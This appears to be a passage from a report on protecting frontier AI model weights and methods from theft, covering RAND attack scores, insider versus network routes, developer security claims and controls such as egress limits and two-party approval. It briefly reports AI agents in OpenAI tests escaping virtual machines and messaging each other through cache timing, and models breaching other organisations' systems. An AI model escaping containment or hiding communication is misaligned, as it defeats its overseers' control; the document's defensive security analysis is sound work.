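Each score covers a 20-percentage-point range in the chance of success, from up to 20% for a score of 1 to more than 80% for a score of 5. The scores are judgements of feasibility, so they can't be read as the share of thefts that would happen by each route.

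### Attacks with and without an insider

RAND's attack categories don't separate insiders from outsiders, and the experts thought insiders could play a part in many of them. The attacks can be regrouped by whether someone with legitimate access has to help knowingly.

Four attacks need an insider: bribery and other cooperation, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, and access that the organisation's leaders approve. Ten could work with or without one, including taking a less secure copy of the weights, planting a device, eavesdropping, and going through a vendor that has access. Sixteen work over a network without an insider, such as phishing, exploiting unpatched software and poisoning a code library. The other eight need no insider either, but they aren't remote intrusions. Most are physical, such as an armed break-in, and two (distillation, and working out a model's weights from its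 answers) don't involve the weights file.

The table gives the average of RAND's scores for each group.

| Group | Attacks | OC3 (crime syndicates and insiders) | OC4 (standard state operations) | OC5 (top-priority state operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs an insider | 4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Works with or without one | 10 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| No insider, over a network | 16 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
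| No insider, physical or by imitation | 8 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

Some of the sorting is debatable. The attack RAND calls organisational leverage, in which an investor pressures a company into adopting his software, is in the second group because the company's managers may be either fooled or complicit. Moving it to the first group would slightly lower that group's averages at OC3 and OC4 but not change the order of the insider and network groups in any column.

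At OC3 and OC4, the network attacks score higher than the insider attacks. Half of them score 5 at OC4, while none of the four insider attacks scores above 4. At OC5 the insider attacks have the higher average, mostly because the network group includes some very difficult attacks, such as planting a backdoor in an encryption standard, that score low even for the strongest states. A thief doesn't have to use those, and eleven of the sixteen network attacks score 5 at OC5, so a top-priority operation has plenty of good options through either the network or insiders.

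The individual scores show more clearly what extra resources buy.

| Attack | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering, such as phishing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access to zero-days in large numbers | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Poisoned code that the developer builds into its own | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Less secure copies of the weights | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
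| Extortion | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching an isolated network digitally | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Phishing already scores 5 at OC3, so a state gains little by spending more on it. The score for placing a candidate rises from 1 to 5, the largest increase in the table, because only a patient organisation can train somebody for a job and wait for them to get it. RAND points out that a state can train candidates before it has picked a target, since many employers look for similar people. North Korea uses a cruder version of this method with its remote workers.

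### What the ratings leave out

A theft usually takes several steps, and RAND rated the steps separately. It counted an attack as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if other attacks had to follow. A route with a lower-rated step can therefore have a better chance overall if it takes fewer steps. As a hypothetical example, suppose a remote theft takes four steps, each with an 80% chance of success. It would succeed about 41% of the time. If a thief instead had a 70% chance of bribing an engineer who can already read the weights, and an 80% chance of getting the file out afterwards, the theft would succeed 56% of the time.

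The example understates hacking's advantages in one respect, because hackers can often repeat a failed step, while an engineer who refuses a bribe may report it. But RAND thinks people overestimate this risk. A recruiter can hide whom he works for and choose a false identity to suit the employee. He might pose as a transparency campaigner to someone who believes their company should be more open, or describe a scheme to slow AI down to someone who thinks it is advancing too fast. If the employee refuses and reports the approach, the company learns little about who was behind it.

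A person deceived in this way still knows that they are taking data, so they are an insider as this report uses the term. But RAND's bribery category also covers an employee who is paid to "try out" a product without knowing that it is malicious. That is closer to phishing, so even RAND's score for bribery does not cover only insiders.

RAND also asked the experts to consider whether an attacker would be willing to attempt the attack, given the cost and risk. A score of 4 for extortion at OC4 may therefore mean that intelligence services would sometimes fail at it, or that they would sometimes decide against it. The difference matters to a developer whose model becomes much more valuable, because a state that was only reluctant could quickly change its mind.

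No single attacker has all of the scores in the OC3 column. The class includes very different attackers, and RAND scored each attack for whichever of them was best at it. The figure for zero-days therefore describes a skilled criminal group, while other figures may describe an employee with access.

Expert opinions varied little on attacks that involve running code, compromising credentials or getting around access controls, but widely on human intelligence, physical access and supply chains. The experts also agreed more about weaker attackers than about states. The scores of 5 for bribery, extortion and candidate placement at OC5 involve both sources of disagreement, so they are among the least certain in the table. Still, the experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk and deserved a lot of effort.

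RAND's published examples have a similar imbalance. It cites breaches at Uber, Microsoft, Dropbox and many other companies as examples of stolen credentials. Its examples of human intelligence come mostly from governments and militaries, including Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI. One of the few examples from a technology company is a software engineer at Motorola.

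Expert ratings can draw on cases the public has never heard of. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. But outsiders can't check secret knowledge, and an expert who has spent a career on hacking operations will know of more secret hacking cases than secret recruitments. Only two of the 32 experts were insider-threat specialists, so the ratings may underestimate the insider threat. They could also overestimate it, if the experts who know about recruitments were more alarmed by them than the facts justify.

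The low scores for reaching an isolated network are good evidence that isolation helps, since RAND scored that attack on the assumption that the network was isolated. Even an ordinary state operation has only a 20% to 40% chance of success, though this rises to between 60% and 80% at OC5. Part of the difficulty is keeping a network isolated. One expert said that automated tests of classified networks that are supposed to be cut off from the internet detect about 300 unintended communications a year. RAND also cites a study of 17 malware families, all probably the work of states, that crossed into isolated networks on USB devices over 15 years. In some of these attacks an unsuspecting employee would have carried the device in, so a thief doesn't always need to recruit somebody to reach an isolated network.

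### Why people matter more when the secret is a method

RAND applied the same approach to algorithmic insights in 2026 and this time identified people as the main concern. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attacks in the same nine categories. Six are new: elicitation (drawing information out of someone in conversation), risks from former employees, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and corrupting training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

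The experts rated human intelligence and weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. In the study of weights, by contrast, bribery, extortion and the other human attacks all scored 1 for amateurs and for professional hackers working alone. An amateur might well hear useful information at a party, but can't bribe a senior engineer to steal a file worth billions of dollars.

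Some of the most valuable training methods are very short. The attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design used in today's language models, is compact enough that participants thought such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call. Many employees also have to know a method to do their jobs. A listening device in a meeting room may therefore be enough to steal a training method, whereas it is at most a first step in the much longer operation of stealing weights.

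Stolen weights give an attacker one working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the attacker trains afterwards, provided they have the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research which found that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who got two years' worth of a rival's methods could do the same work with about an eighth of the computing power. A thief who takes the weights may also be able to work out some of the methods used to make them.

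Much of the experts' concern was about employees who would not knowingly help a spy but who talk too freely at conferences or among friends. The finding that people are the weakest point in protecting methods therefore gives little support to the claim that disloyal employees are the main danger to weights.

The scores in the two studies also measure different things. For weights, RAND asked for the chance that an attack would succeed. For insights, 20 experts marked each attack as feasible or not, and RAND converted the totals to a five-point scale. An attack that nearly every expert considers barely feasible would get a high score under the second method but could get a low one under the first. The rankings within each study are more reliable than comparisons of scores between the two.

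A developer may protect its weights and methods unequally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 protection of its weights but only level 2 for its insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. The company would still have to worry about methods that help a thief reach the weights, such as knowledge of how it stores them.

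### Whom the developers say they can stop

Anthropic's safety policy of May 2025, since rewritten, was unusually specific about attackers. For its most capable models at the time, the company aimed to stop criminal hackers, corporate espionage teams and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It did not aim to stop states that targeted it specifically, because it reasoned that the models would not add much to what such states could already do.

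The policy covered basic insider risk but excluded what it called sophisticated insiders, meaning people with access to the systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who proposed the upload limits described earlier, objected that this left out the employees best placed to steal the weights. The exclusion can be defended as honest, since a company that can't yet stop a trusted engineer shouldn't claim that it can. But it means that the policy's promise about insiders applied mainly to people who would first have to get past the same barriers as a hacker with an ordinary employee's account.

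Outsiders have also argued about whether the policy covered threats from cloud providers' staff. Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by Amazon and Google, among others, and Google competes with Anthropic. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in 2025 that a promise to stop corporate espionage teams had to cover threats from senior people at these companies, some of whom could arrange physical access to the machines. He doubted that Anthropic could keep such a promise. Anthropic said it applied the same security standard in every cloud that ran its models.

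That answer leaves unclear whether the policy, which covered corporate spies but not sophisticated insiders, would have covered theft by an administrator at a cloud company. If she acted on her employer's orders, she seems to be a corporate spy. If she acted alone and her job gave her access to the machines that process weights, "sophisticated insider" fits better, even though her theft would look the same to Anthropic.

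The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's security levels. They recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or hacking, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so a model could meet the lower recommendation and still be open to theft by staff. These are recommendations for models that reach a given capability, and they don't show how well the company protects its weights today.

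OpenAI has made the broadest statement. Its spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states, The Indian Express reported in November 2026. She did not claim that these protections would stop any of these attackers.

### What OpenAI's employees warned about

The same Reuters report describes a long dispute inside OpenAI about security. Five people familiar with it said that some employees had raised concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and had taken them to the company's leaders and board. The employees argued that controls were so loose that outsiders, including foreign governments, could learn about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. Some of them came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

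The complaints were mainly about how much each person at the company could see. Besides the shared code repository, OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three people also told Reuters that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the closed environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the company did not always check whether the changes had introduced flaws.

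In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" about his concern that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some board members after a hacker gained access to the company's internal messages. Will DePue, who resigned as a researcher in April 2026, attributed the problem to competition, writing on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

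OpenAI told Reuters that it now reviews its internal tools regularly, and both the company and one of the five people said it had restricted access to sensitive work. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, has taken charge of securing its internal systems and in August moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to people familiar with the matter. After Reuters asked for comment, the company announced another round of security work.

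The employees' account deserves some weight because they knew the systems and Hacktron's researchers later reached the repository that the complaints were about. But most of the sources are unnamed, Reuters does not say how recent their knowledge is, and employees with complaints are more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter.

The warnings apply to both insider and remote threats, since wide internal access helps both a recruited employee and a hacker with a stolen password. The employees apparently spoke more about what outsiders could get than about disloyal colleagues. They mostly described code and research, and the report contains no evidence of how many people can access the weights.

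### Is the industry near SL3?

Some people who follow AI security place the leading developers near SL3, the level that should stop crime syndicates and insiders. No public audit confirms or refutes this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures required at the lower levels (1 and 2). They write that developers can probably begin working on level 3 for insights now.

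The 2026 break-ins provide a partial check on these assessments. RAND defines the stronger outside attackers in OC3 as roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to $1 million. Neither Hacktron nor Cathedral came close to that limit, so the systems they reached were not at SL3 when the researchers got in.

The systems that hold the weights might still have met SL3. RAND defines a security level for a particular system, and a company could sensibly protect its weights much better than its sales records. But SL3 also requires suppliers to be about as secure as the developer itself, and both break-ins started with a supplier's software. A developer that claims SL3 for its weights would have to show that attackers could not reach the weights through any of those suppliers.

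The insider half of SL3 is even harder to check from outside. Researchers can earn bounties for showing that they broke into a company, but no bounty programme pays engineers to show that they could have stolen the weights. A developer might therefore be near SL3 against hackers and well below it against its own staff, or the reverse, and use the same label in both cases.

The experts disagreed about how much protection the higher security levels would provide. RAND reports that opinions ranged from SL3 measures being enough against every attacker, including states, to no system being able to seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A developer at SL3 has largely solved the problem if the first view is right, whereas under the second, even SL5 would only force a determined state to put more effort into a theft it would still carry out. RAND's own definition of SL5 falls between these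 views but is closer to the second.

### Forecasts of theft

In June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the future of AI. He predicted that unless security improved, American developers would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. He was concerned mainly with methods and secondarily with weights. The routes he described mostly involved people. He wrote that researchers talked about their work at parties in San Francisco, and that a rival could offer someone who knew the secrets $100 million to change employers.

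No public proof that he was right had emerged when the 24 months ended in June 2026. Chinese companies' distillation campaigns don't count as proof, because they don't require a researcher to reveal secrets or a recruited insider. Ding's thefts from Google don't count either, because they concerned chips and data centres and happened before the forecast. But a breakthrough leaked in conversation would leave no log, and the company that lost it might never know, so the forecast is hard to prove true or false. It was also conditional on security not improving, and OpenAI says its security has improved since.

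*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a theft of model weights in February 2027. China's leaders order both their spies and their hackers to steal the weights of Agent-2, a model trained by a fictional American developer. An AI agent that monitors network traffic notices an unusual transfer and raises the alarm, but too late to prevent the theft.

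That date hasn't arrived, so only the scenario's description of the period before the theft can be scored so far. In that description, the developer is at about SL2 in early 2026, still working towards protection against insiders and the best criminal groups, and far from protection against states. This fits the 2026 break-ins reasonably well for ordinary business systems, but there is no public evidence either way for the systems that hold weights.

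Romeo Dean wrote a separate security forecast to accompany the scenario. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite it as an example of a quantitative approach to the impact of theft, but they decline to attempt one themselves and leave each developer to decide which of its methods matter most. Their caution is understandable, because the damage from a theft depends on how quickly the thief could have reached the same point alone, which nobody outside the thief's laboratories knows.

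The scenario's combination of spies and hackers is plausible for a state that has used both against the same industry, as China did with American aviation, but it is only one hypothetical theft. If a similar theft happened in 2027, nobody could say which route had mattered more until investigators found out whether the spies had supplied something the hackers could not have obtained themselves.

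## Technical controls, and which route each one closes

Some security controls stop only outside hackers, while others also make it harder for employees to steal the weights. A developer choosing between them needs to know which thieves each one stops, how much it slows research and how it can fail.

RAND's 2024 study lists suitable measures for each security level and suggests numbers for some of them as a guide, not a standard. The experts it consulted agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which ones provide most of the protection.

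### Fewer copies and fewer people

A developer can't guard copies of its weights that it doesn't know about. At SL2, RAND wants developers to encrypt the weights, keep them on servers rather than laptops, and either block stray copies or regularly search for them. At SL3, only a few centrally managed copies exist, perhaps one each for training, research and production, and a researcher can't make another. SL3 also requires approval from several people, including a senior executive, to copy the weights to a new data centre.

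Central storage works against both routes, because a stray copy on a weakly guarded server is as useful to a hacker as to a dishonest engineer. Researchers can no longer freely copy a model to another machine for experiments. The control fails if someone overlooks a copy, for example in an old backup. Central storage also makes the systems that manage the remaining copies more attractive to attack, since whoever controls them can reach every copy.

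Limiting how many people have access also works against both routes. RAND suggests that at SL3, at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 to work on them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 to copy them. Permissions should expire, so that nobody keeps access they no longer use.

Cutting the number of people with access reduces the risk by a smaller proportion. Suppose that 1% of engineers would take a bribe. A group of 1,000 almost certainly includes at least one of them, while a group of 50 has about a 40% chance and a group of 20 about an 18% chance. These numbers are invented, but they show why a determined recruiter might still find someone to bribe even after a severe cut.

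Researchers who lose access to the weights have to ask a colleague to run their experiments or wait for a tool that runs them safely. The limit can also fail even if everyone on the access list follows the rules, because an administrator of the access system may be able to add himself, and a hacker with a forged token can pose as someone on the list. A limit on people also misses AI agents and automated programs that can read the weights, unless the developer counts them too.

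### A second person's approval

Two-party authorisation mainly defends against an insider acting alone. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's version, in which an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get another person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

RAND applies the same rule to changes in the code that controls access to the weights, because someone who can alter that code can get access without permission. It warns developers to look for ways around the rule, such as a command that forces a change through without review.

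A hacker who has taken over one employee's account still needs approval from a second account, just as a dishonest employee would, but a hacker with two accounts could make a request with one and approve it with the other. At SL4, RAND therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a code change, so that an intruder can't do both while the accounts' owners are asleep.

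Two-person approval can fail even when the approver is honest. A recruited engineer with a plausible reason needs only a colleague who trusts him, and people who approve dozens of requests a week will probably stop reading them carefully. Researchers also have to wait until an approver is available, which puts pressure on the developer to allow exceptions for urgent work. A thief would look for an exception that lets one person act alone at night.

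### Interfaces that don't hand over the file

Most researchers need to use or adjust a model but don't need to read its weights. A hardened interface lets them do this through software that carries out specific tasks and returns only the results. To train a model further, for example, a researcher could send in data and corrections while the weights stay on the protected machine.

Such interfaces are easy to get wrong. RAND gives the example of a seemingly harmless function that returns a single weight. A thief could call it repeatedly until he had all the weights. The security team therefore has to check whether each function copies the file directly and whether somebody could misuse it.

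For researchers who need to run their own code, RAND suggests a secure machine that limits how much data can leave it, perhaps to a total of less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. RAND also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each of up to 50 researchers. For a model of 1.05 terabytes, the size of Mistral Large 4, 50 full quotas would exceed that limit, allowing 600 gigabytes a year instead of 10.5. With one quota, a researcher would need more than twelve years to take out the heavily compressed copy of 151 gigabytes. A hacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need about three months. The limit on the total is therefore much more important than the quota for each person.

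Researchers with more demanding work can use an isolated room, where they may do anything with the weights but may not bring in or take out electronic devices.

This is probably the control that disrupts researchers' work most. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular debugging and interpretability software, need full access to the weights and so meet none of these conditions. Engineers would have to rewrite the tools or move the work into the isolated room. The control covers most of the people who work with models every day, and any hacker who steals their accounts, but not the engineers who maintain the interface, who may be able to bypass it.

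### Encryption while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects a stored file, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to use them. An administrator of the machine, or a hacker who has taken it over, may then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing closes this gap with a protected area inside the processor. That area generates its own encryption key and never releases it. It decrypts the weights, runs only code that the developer has checked and signed, and lets out only the model's answers.

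The control is most useful against people who run the machines without needing the weights, such as a cloud provider's administrators. It stops both those people and hackers using their accounts. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was a good next step.

Confidential computing doesn't stop someone who can get malicious code signed, so it depends on two-party authorisation of code changes. Flaws in the chip could also defeat it, and the developer can't easily find them. In mid-2024, RAND considered confidential computing on AI chips not yet ready for production, and the versions available then didn't resist physical attack. Newer chips may have changed this. The protection also makes faults harder to diagnose, because researchers can't look into the protected memory.

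### Isolation and egress limits in practice

Isolation closes most remote routes by cutting the connection that hackers depend on, but it does much less about an insider in the building.

Isolation is hard to achieve, as OpenAI found in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it cut most of the connections between its research machines and the internet but kept some for measurements, logs and logins. It then had AI agents attack the remaining services, and they found flaws in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that the agents escaped from virtual machines meant to contain them. Some passed messages to one another by changing data in a processor's memory cache and timing how long it took to load.

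OpenAI designed this isolation to keep models in, and its test agents started inside it. A hacker would first have to break in, but malware from a poisoned code library would start where the agents did, so the results are good evidence about how data could get out.

Isolation makes work harder for researchers, who can't look something up online or download a library. It also complicates training, because many new models are meant to browse the web. OpenAI gives its agents an "offline world" of stored web pages to use instead.

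Machines that serve the public can't work in isolation. RAND recommends developing a simple device for them that would hold the weights and do nothing except answer queries. It would be similar to the hardware that banks and others use to guard encryption keys.

Egress limits are a compromise between isolation and an open connection. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce them, for instance with cables that can't carry data faster than the limit allows. It suggests a total limit of 5% of the size of the weights per year, which would be about 52 gigabytes for Mistral Large 4. OpenAI's text output in early 2024, even compressed to a tenth of its size, would have reached that limit in about two days. The suggested limit might suit a research cluster, but a popular service would need a much looser one.

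RAND's experts argued heatedly about egress limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. RAND also warns that a thief may not need all the weights. Many models divide their weights into groups called "experts" and use only some of them for each token, so a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. RAND advises developers to set limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is.

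In 2025, Anthropic called its own egress limits "preliminary" but said they had already forced it to learn what data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect intrusions. It expects eventually to make the limits strict enough that stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, Anthropic enforces the limits in its network rather than in hardware. Someone who controls the network's settings might therefore be able to raise a limit remotely, which would be impossible if the limit were the physical capacity of a cable.

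### Login, patching and suppliers

Hardware security keys resist phishing because a key responds only to the genuine website, so a fake page gets nothing it can reuse. RAND recommends that staff use one every time they access weights, or whenever about a minute has passed since they last used it. This closes the most common remote route, and staff only have to touch a button. It doesn't stop insiders, and it can fail against hackers who steal a token after login, which is how Hacktron got into OpenAI employees' accounts. Requiring the key only at the start of the day would not have helped, but requiring it before Codex could access the code might have.

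Fast patching closes remote routes too. At SL3, RAND calls for critical security updates within two days on personal devices and seven days on production systems, compared with seven and 21 days at SL2. Any device that misses the deadline loses access. Patching interrupts work, and restarting machines during a long training run can be costly. Patching can't stop zero-days, and two days may already be too slow for other flaws. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time from discovery of a flaw to a confirmed exploit has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours.

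Installing every update immediately is also risky, because an update may contain malicious code. SolarWinds' customers installed a Russian backdoor when they updated the company's software. A developer that wants to patch quickly needs to verify who made each update and how they built it.

Restrictions on suppliers guard against both hackers who break into a supplier and insiders who work for one. At SL3, RAND would bar outside services from accessing the weights. Any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach other sensitive material would have to be as secure as the developer. Anthropic says that partners who run its models must apply controls equivalent to its own, including approval by more than one person. It also uses allowlisting on employees' computers, which blocks any program that isn't on an approved list.

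These rules deprive researchers of convenient tools, and no developer could write all of its own software. RAND cites a finding that 48% of open-source codebases contain at least one known high-risk flaw. The rules can also fail in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. This may have been the same episode as the Discord group's access. Anthropic ended the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but learned about it only from an outside tip. The key didn't give access to the weights, and nobody took them.

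### Testing by outsiders

Outside red-teaming, in which a developer hires people to attack its systems, closes no route by itself, but it can find gaps in every other control. At SL3, RAND calls for a well-funded elite team with access to the system's design and code, and an employee's login so it can test what an insider could do. At SL4, RAND also calls for the team to try to get the weights out.

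Testing is expensive, and the testers learn a great deal about the developer's weaknesses, so the developer has to trust them as much as its own staff. Tests are of little use if nobody acts on the results. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that independent researchers found ways to view OpenAI's internal messages and code, and that the company at first disregarded their findings. OpenAI later raised its top reward for such reports to $172,000, about 26 times what it paid Hacktron, and said that Cathedral, the firm that broke into Anthropic, would help test its defences, according to a November 3 statement quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*.

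A developer can also set a trap, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to use. Accessing the file sets off an alarm. RAND includes such traps at SL3 but reports that many experts consider them ineffective. They would be more likely to catch an intruder exploring the network than an engineer who knows where the real weights are.

| Control | Remote intrusion | Insider | Main cost to research | How it can fail |
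|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central storage | Yes | Yes | No private copies | An overlooked copy |
| Fewer people with access | Yes | Yes | Dependence on colleagues | Forged tokens; administrators who add themselves |
| Two-party authorisation | Partly | Yes, if the insider acts alone | Waiting for approval | Careless approval; emergency exceptions |
| Hardened interfaces | Yes | Yes, for most researchers | Rewriting tools | A function that leaks weights |
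| Confidential computing | Yes, on the protected machine | Yes, for machine administrators | Harder debugging | Chip flaws; malicious signed code |
| Network isolation | Yes | Little | No internet | Forgotten connections; carried devices |
| Egress limits | Yes | Yes, over the network | Less data out | Carried devices; a raised limit |
| Phishing-resistant login | Yes | No | Very small | Tokens stolen after login |
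| Fast patching | Yes | No | Interruptions | Zero-days; poisoned updates |
| Supplier restrictions | Yes | Yes, at suppliers | Fewer tools | A supplier that breaks the rules |
| Outside red-teaming | Finds gaps | Finds gaps, if testers get a staff login | Staff time | Ignored findings |

### What developers say they have done

Almost everything known about developers' controls comes from the developers, who have a reason to sound secure and another reason not to give details.

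| Developer | Measure | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two-party authorisation, early egress limits, allowlisting, cryptographically signed code changes | May 2025 | Self-reported |
| Anthropic | Rules for outside organisations that test unreleased models | August 2026 | Self-reported |
| OpenAI | Stronger isolation, fewer permanent permissions, removal of risky shared services | August 2026 | Self-reported |
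| OpenAI | A quarter of production engineers moved to security | August 2026 | One unnamed person, through Reuters |
| OpenAI | No internet access during frontier training | October 2026 | Self-reported |
| OpenAI | Higher bounties and tests with Cathedral | November 2026 | Self-reported; the tests were still planned |
| Google DeepMind | Recommended levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on the model | 2025 | Published policy, not evidence of adoption |

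Anthropic's account is the most detailed. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, with more than 100 new security controls. It said that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related jobs, while the standard expected 5% to 10%. Outside auditors had reviewed the early design of the controls and suggested improvements. But the company listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining tasks, so the controls did not yet apply everywhere. Two-party authorisation and egress limits should also hinder sophisticated insiders, who were outside the standard's scope.

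Later changes are harder to follow. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the company had selected and begun work on two "moonshot" research projects by April 2026. The company removed some details from the public version to avoid helping attackers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, says the company asked every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with weaker cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The request followed incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, so it was not mainly a response to theft.

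Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI likewise tightened its research systems after an attack, the one on Hugging Face, and accepted significant costs and delays to its research. It cut permanent permissions, which reduces what a stolen account or a dishonest employee can reach at any moment. Its new monitoring of AI agents increases the computing power needed for the monitored work by an estimated 20%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI also uses AI to look for excessive permissions and unintended connections between its systems.

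By November, OpenAI was describing a stricter arrangement. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that network barriers now cut the company's whole research cluster off from the internet, and that its strongest models continuously test them by trying to get out. OpenAI's admission that these tests found many flaws is more credible than most self-reported claims because it is unflattering.

Google DeepMind's policy recommends security levels but does not specify which controls to use. It recommends SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. If the company follows RAND's benchmarks, this would mean hardened interfaces, two-party authorisation and strict limits on access.

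No developer has claimed to reach SL5. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes supervised access for everyone, software written internally or by an extremely reliable supplier, and a rule that security comes before keeping a service running. For instance, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault. RAND thought that meeting the whole benchmark would probably require help from national security agencies, and that some of the work could take years. Developers can design new data centres around the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, but it offers no protection until they build to it, and buildings and chips take longer to change than software.

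### Does remote access come first?

Developers can't build all of these controls at once. Some people argue for fixing remote access first, while others argue that insiders are the bigger threat. A simple calculation shows when each claim is right.

Suppose a developer faces a 30% chance of remote theft and a 5% chance of insider theft in a given year, and the two are independent. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.70 × 0.95), or 33.5%. The 30% and 5% figures are invented.

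| Situation | Remote theft | Insider theft | At least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 5% | 33.5% |
| Insider risk halved | 30% | 2.5% | 31.8% |
| Remote risk halved | 15% | 5% | 19.3% |
| Both halved | 15% | 2.5% | 17.1% |
| Remote risk cut by nine-tenths | 3% | 5% | 7.9% |
| The same, but the attacker recruits harder | 3% | 10% | 12.7% |

From this starting point, it makes sense to fix remote access first, because halving the remote risk lowers the total by about 14 percentage points, eight times as much as halving the insider risk. But if halving the insider risk cost less than an eighth as much as halving the remote risk, starting there would give a developer more protection per dollar.

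Once the developer has cut the remote risk to 3%, most of the remaining risk comes from insiders, so halving the insider risk helps more than halving the remote risk again. Insiders can therefore be the main problem for a developer with excellent network security, but not for one whose suppliers' software is easy to hack. The break-ins of 2026 showed that leading developers' ordinary business systems were vulnerable through suppliers' software, though the systems that hold weights may not have been.

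A state that can no longer get in over the network may put more effort into recruiting staff. If this doubles the insider risk, the total rises from 7.9% to 12.7%, still much less than the 33.5% without the network security. The insider risk would have to rise above 31% to cancel out the benefit. Fixing remote access is therefore still worthwhile, but the risk of switching is a good reason to start on insider controls before the network work is finished, since a state may already have placed someone on the staff.

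The weakest part of the example is its assumption that the two risks are independent. One state may be behind both, and it may combine them by paying an employee for a login. A criminal group is less likely to switch routes, because it can steal from somebody else. The example also needs numbers that nobody has. If the true risks were 5% for remote theft and 30% for insider theft, the advice would reverse.

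A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing controls that treat every user as possibly compromised. RAND points out that reducing the risk from insiders also reduces the risk from hackers who pose as them. If no single account can copy the weights, it matters much less whether the person using the account is a dishonest engineer, an engineer under threat or a hacker in another country. Central storage, limited access, two-party authorisation, hardened interfaces and egress limits all work this way. An attacker also gains less by switching routes, because the same controls cover both. If such controls halved both risks in the last row of the table, the total would fall from 12.7% to 6.4%.

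Developers still have to choose between some controls, because login keys and patching do nothing about insiders, and only physical security can stop someone from walking out with a drive. The people who run the shared controls may also be able to switch them off. RAND recommends independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. To protect against its own administrators, a developer would also have to make sure that no one person runs more than one layer.

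## Staff vetting, monitoring and legal duties

Technical controls depend on the people who run them, so developers also try to hire trustworthy people and to notice when one of them becomes a risk. Companies call this work an insider-threat programme, and RAND includes one among its measures for SL3.

### What an insider-threat programme does

Before hiring, an employer confirms an applicant's identity, education and past jobs, and usually looks for a criminal record. It can run deeper checks on the few people who will be able to copy the weights, for instance by interviewing former colleagues and asking about business interests abroad. A proper identity check would stop many of North Korea's remote workers, who depend on false names.

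After staff join, managers periodically review who can open which systems and remove permissions that are no longer needed. Monitoring software records what each account does and compares it with the account's usual behaviour. It might raise an alert if an engineer who works on a phone app starts looking for the servers that hold the weights. An analyst then looks for an innocent explanation, such as a change of role, before anyone questions the engineer.

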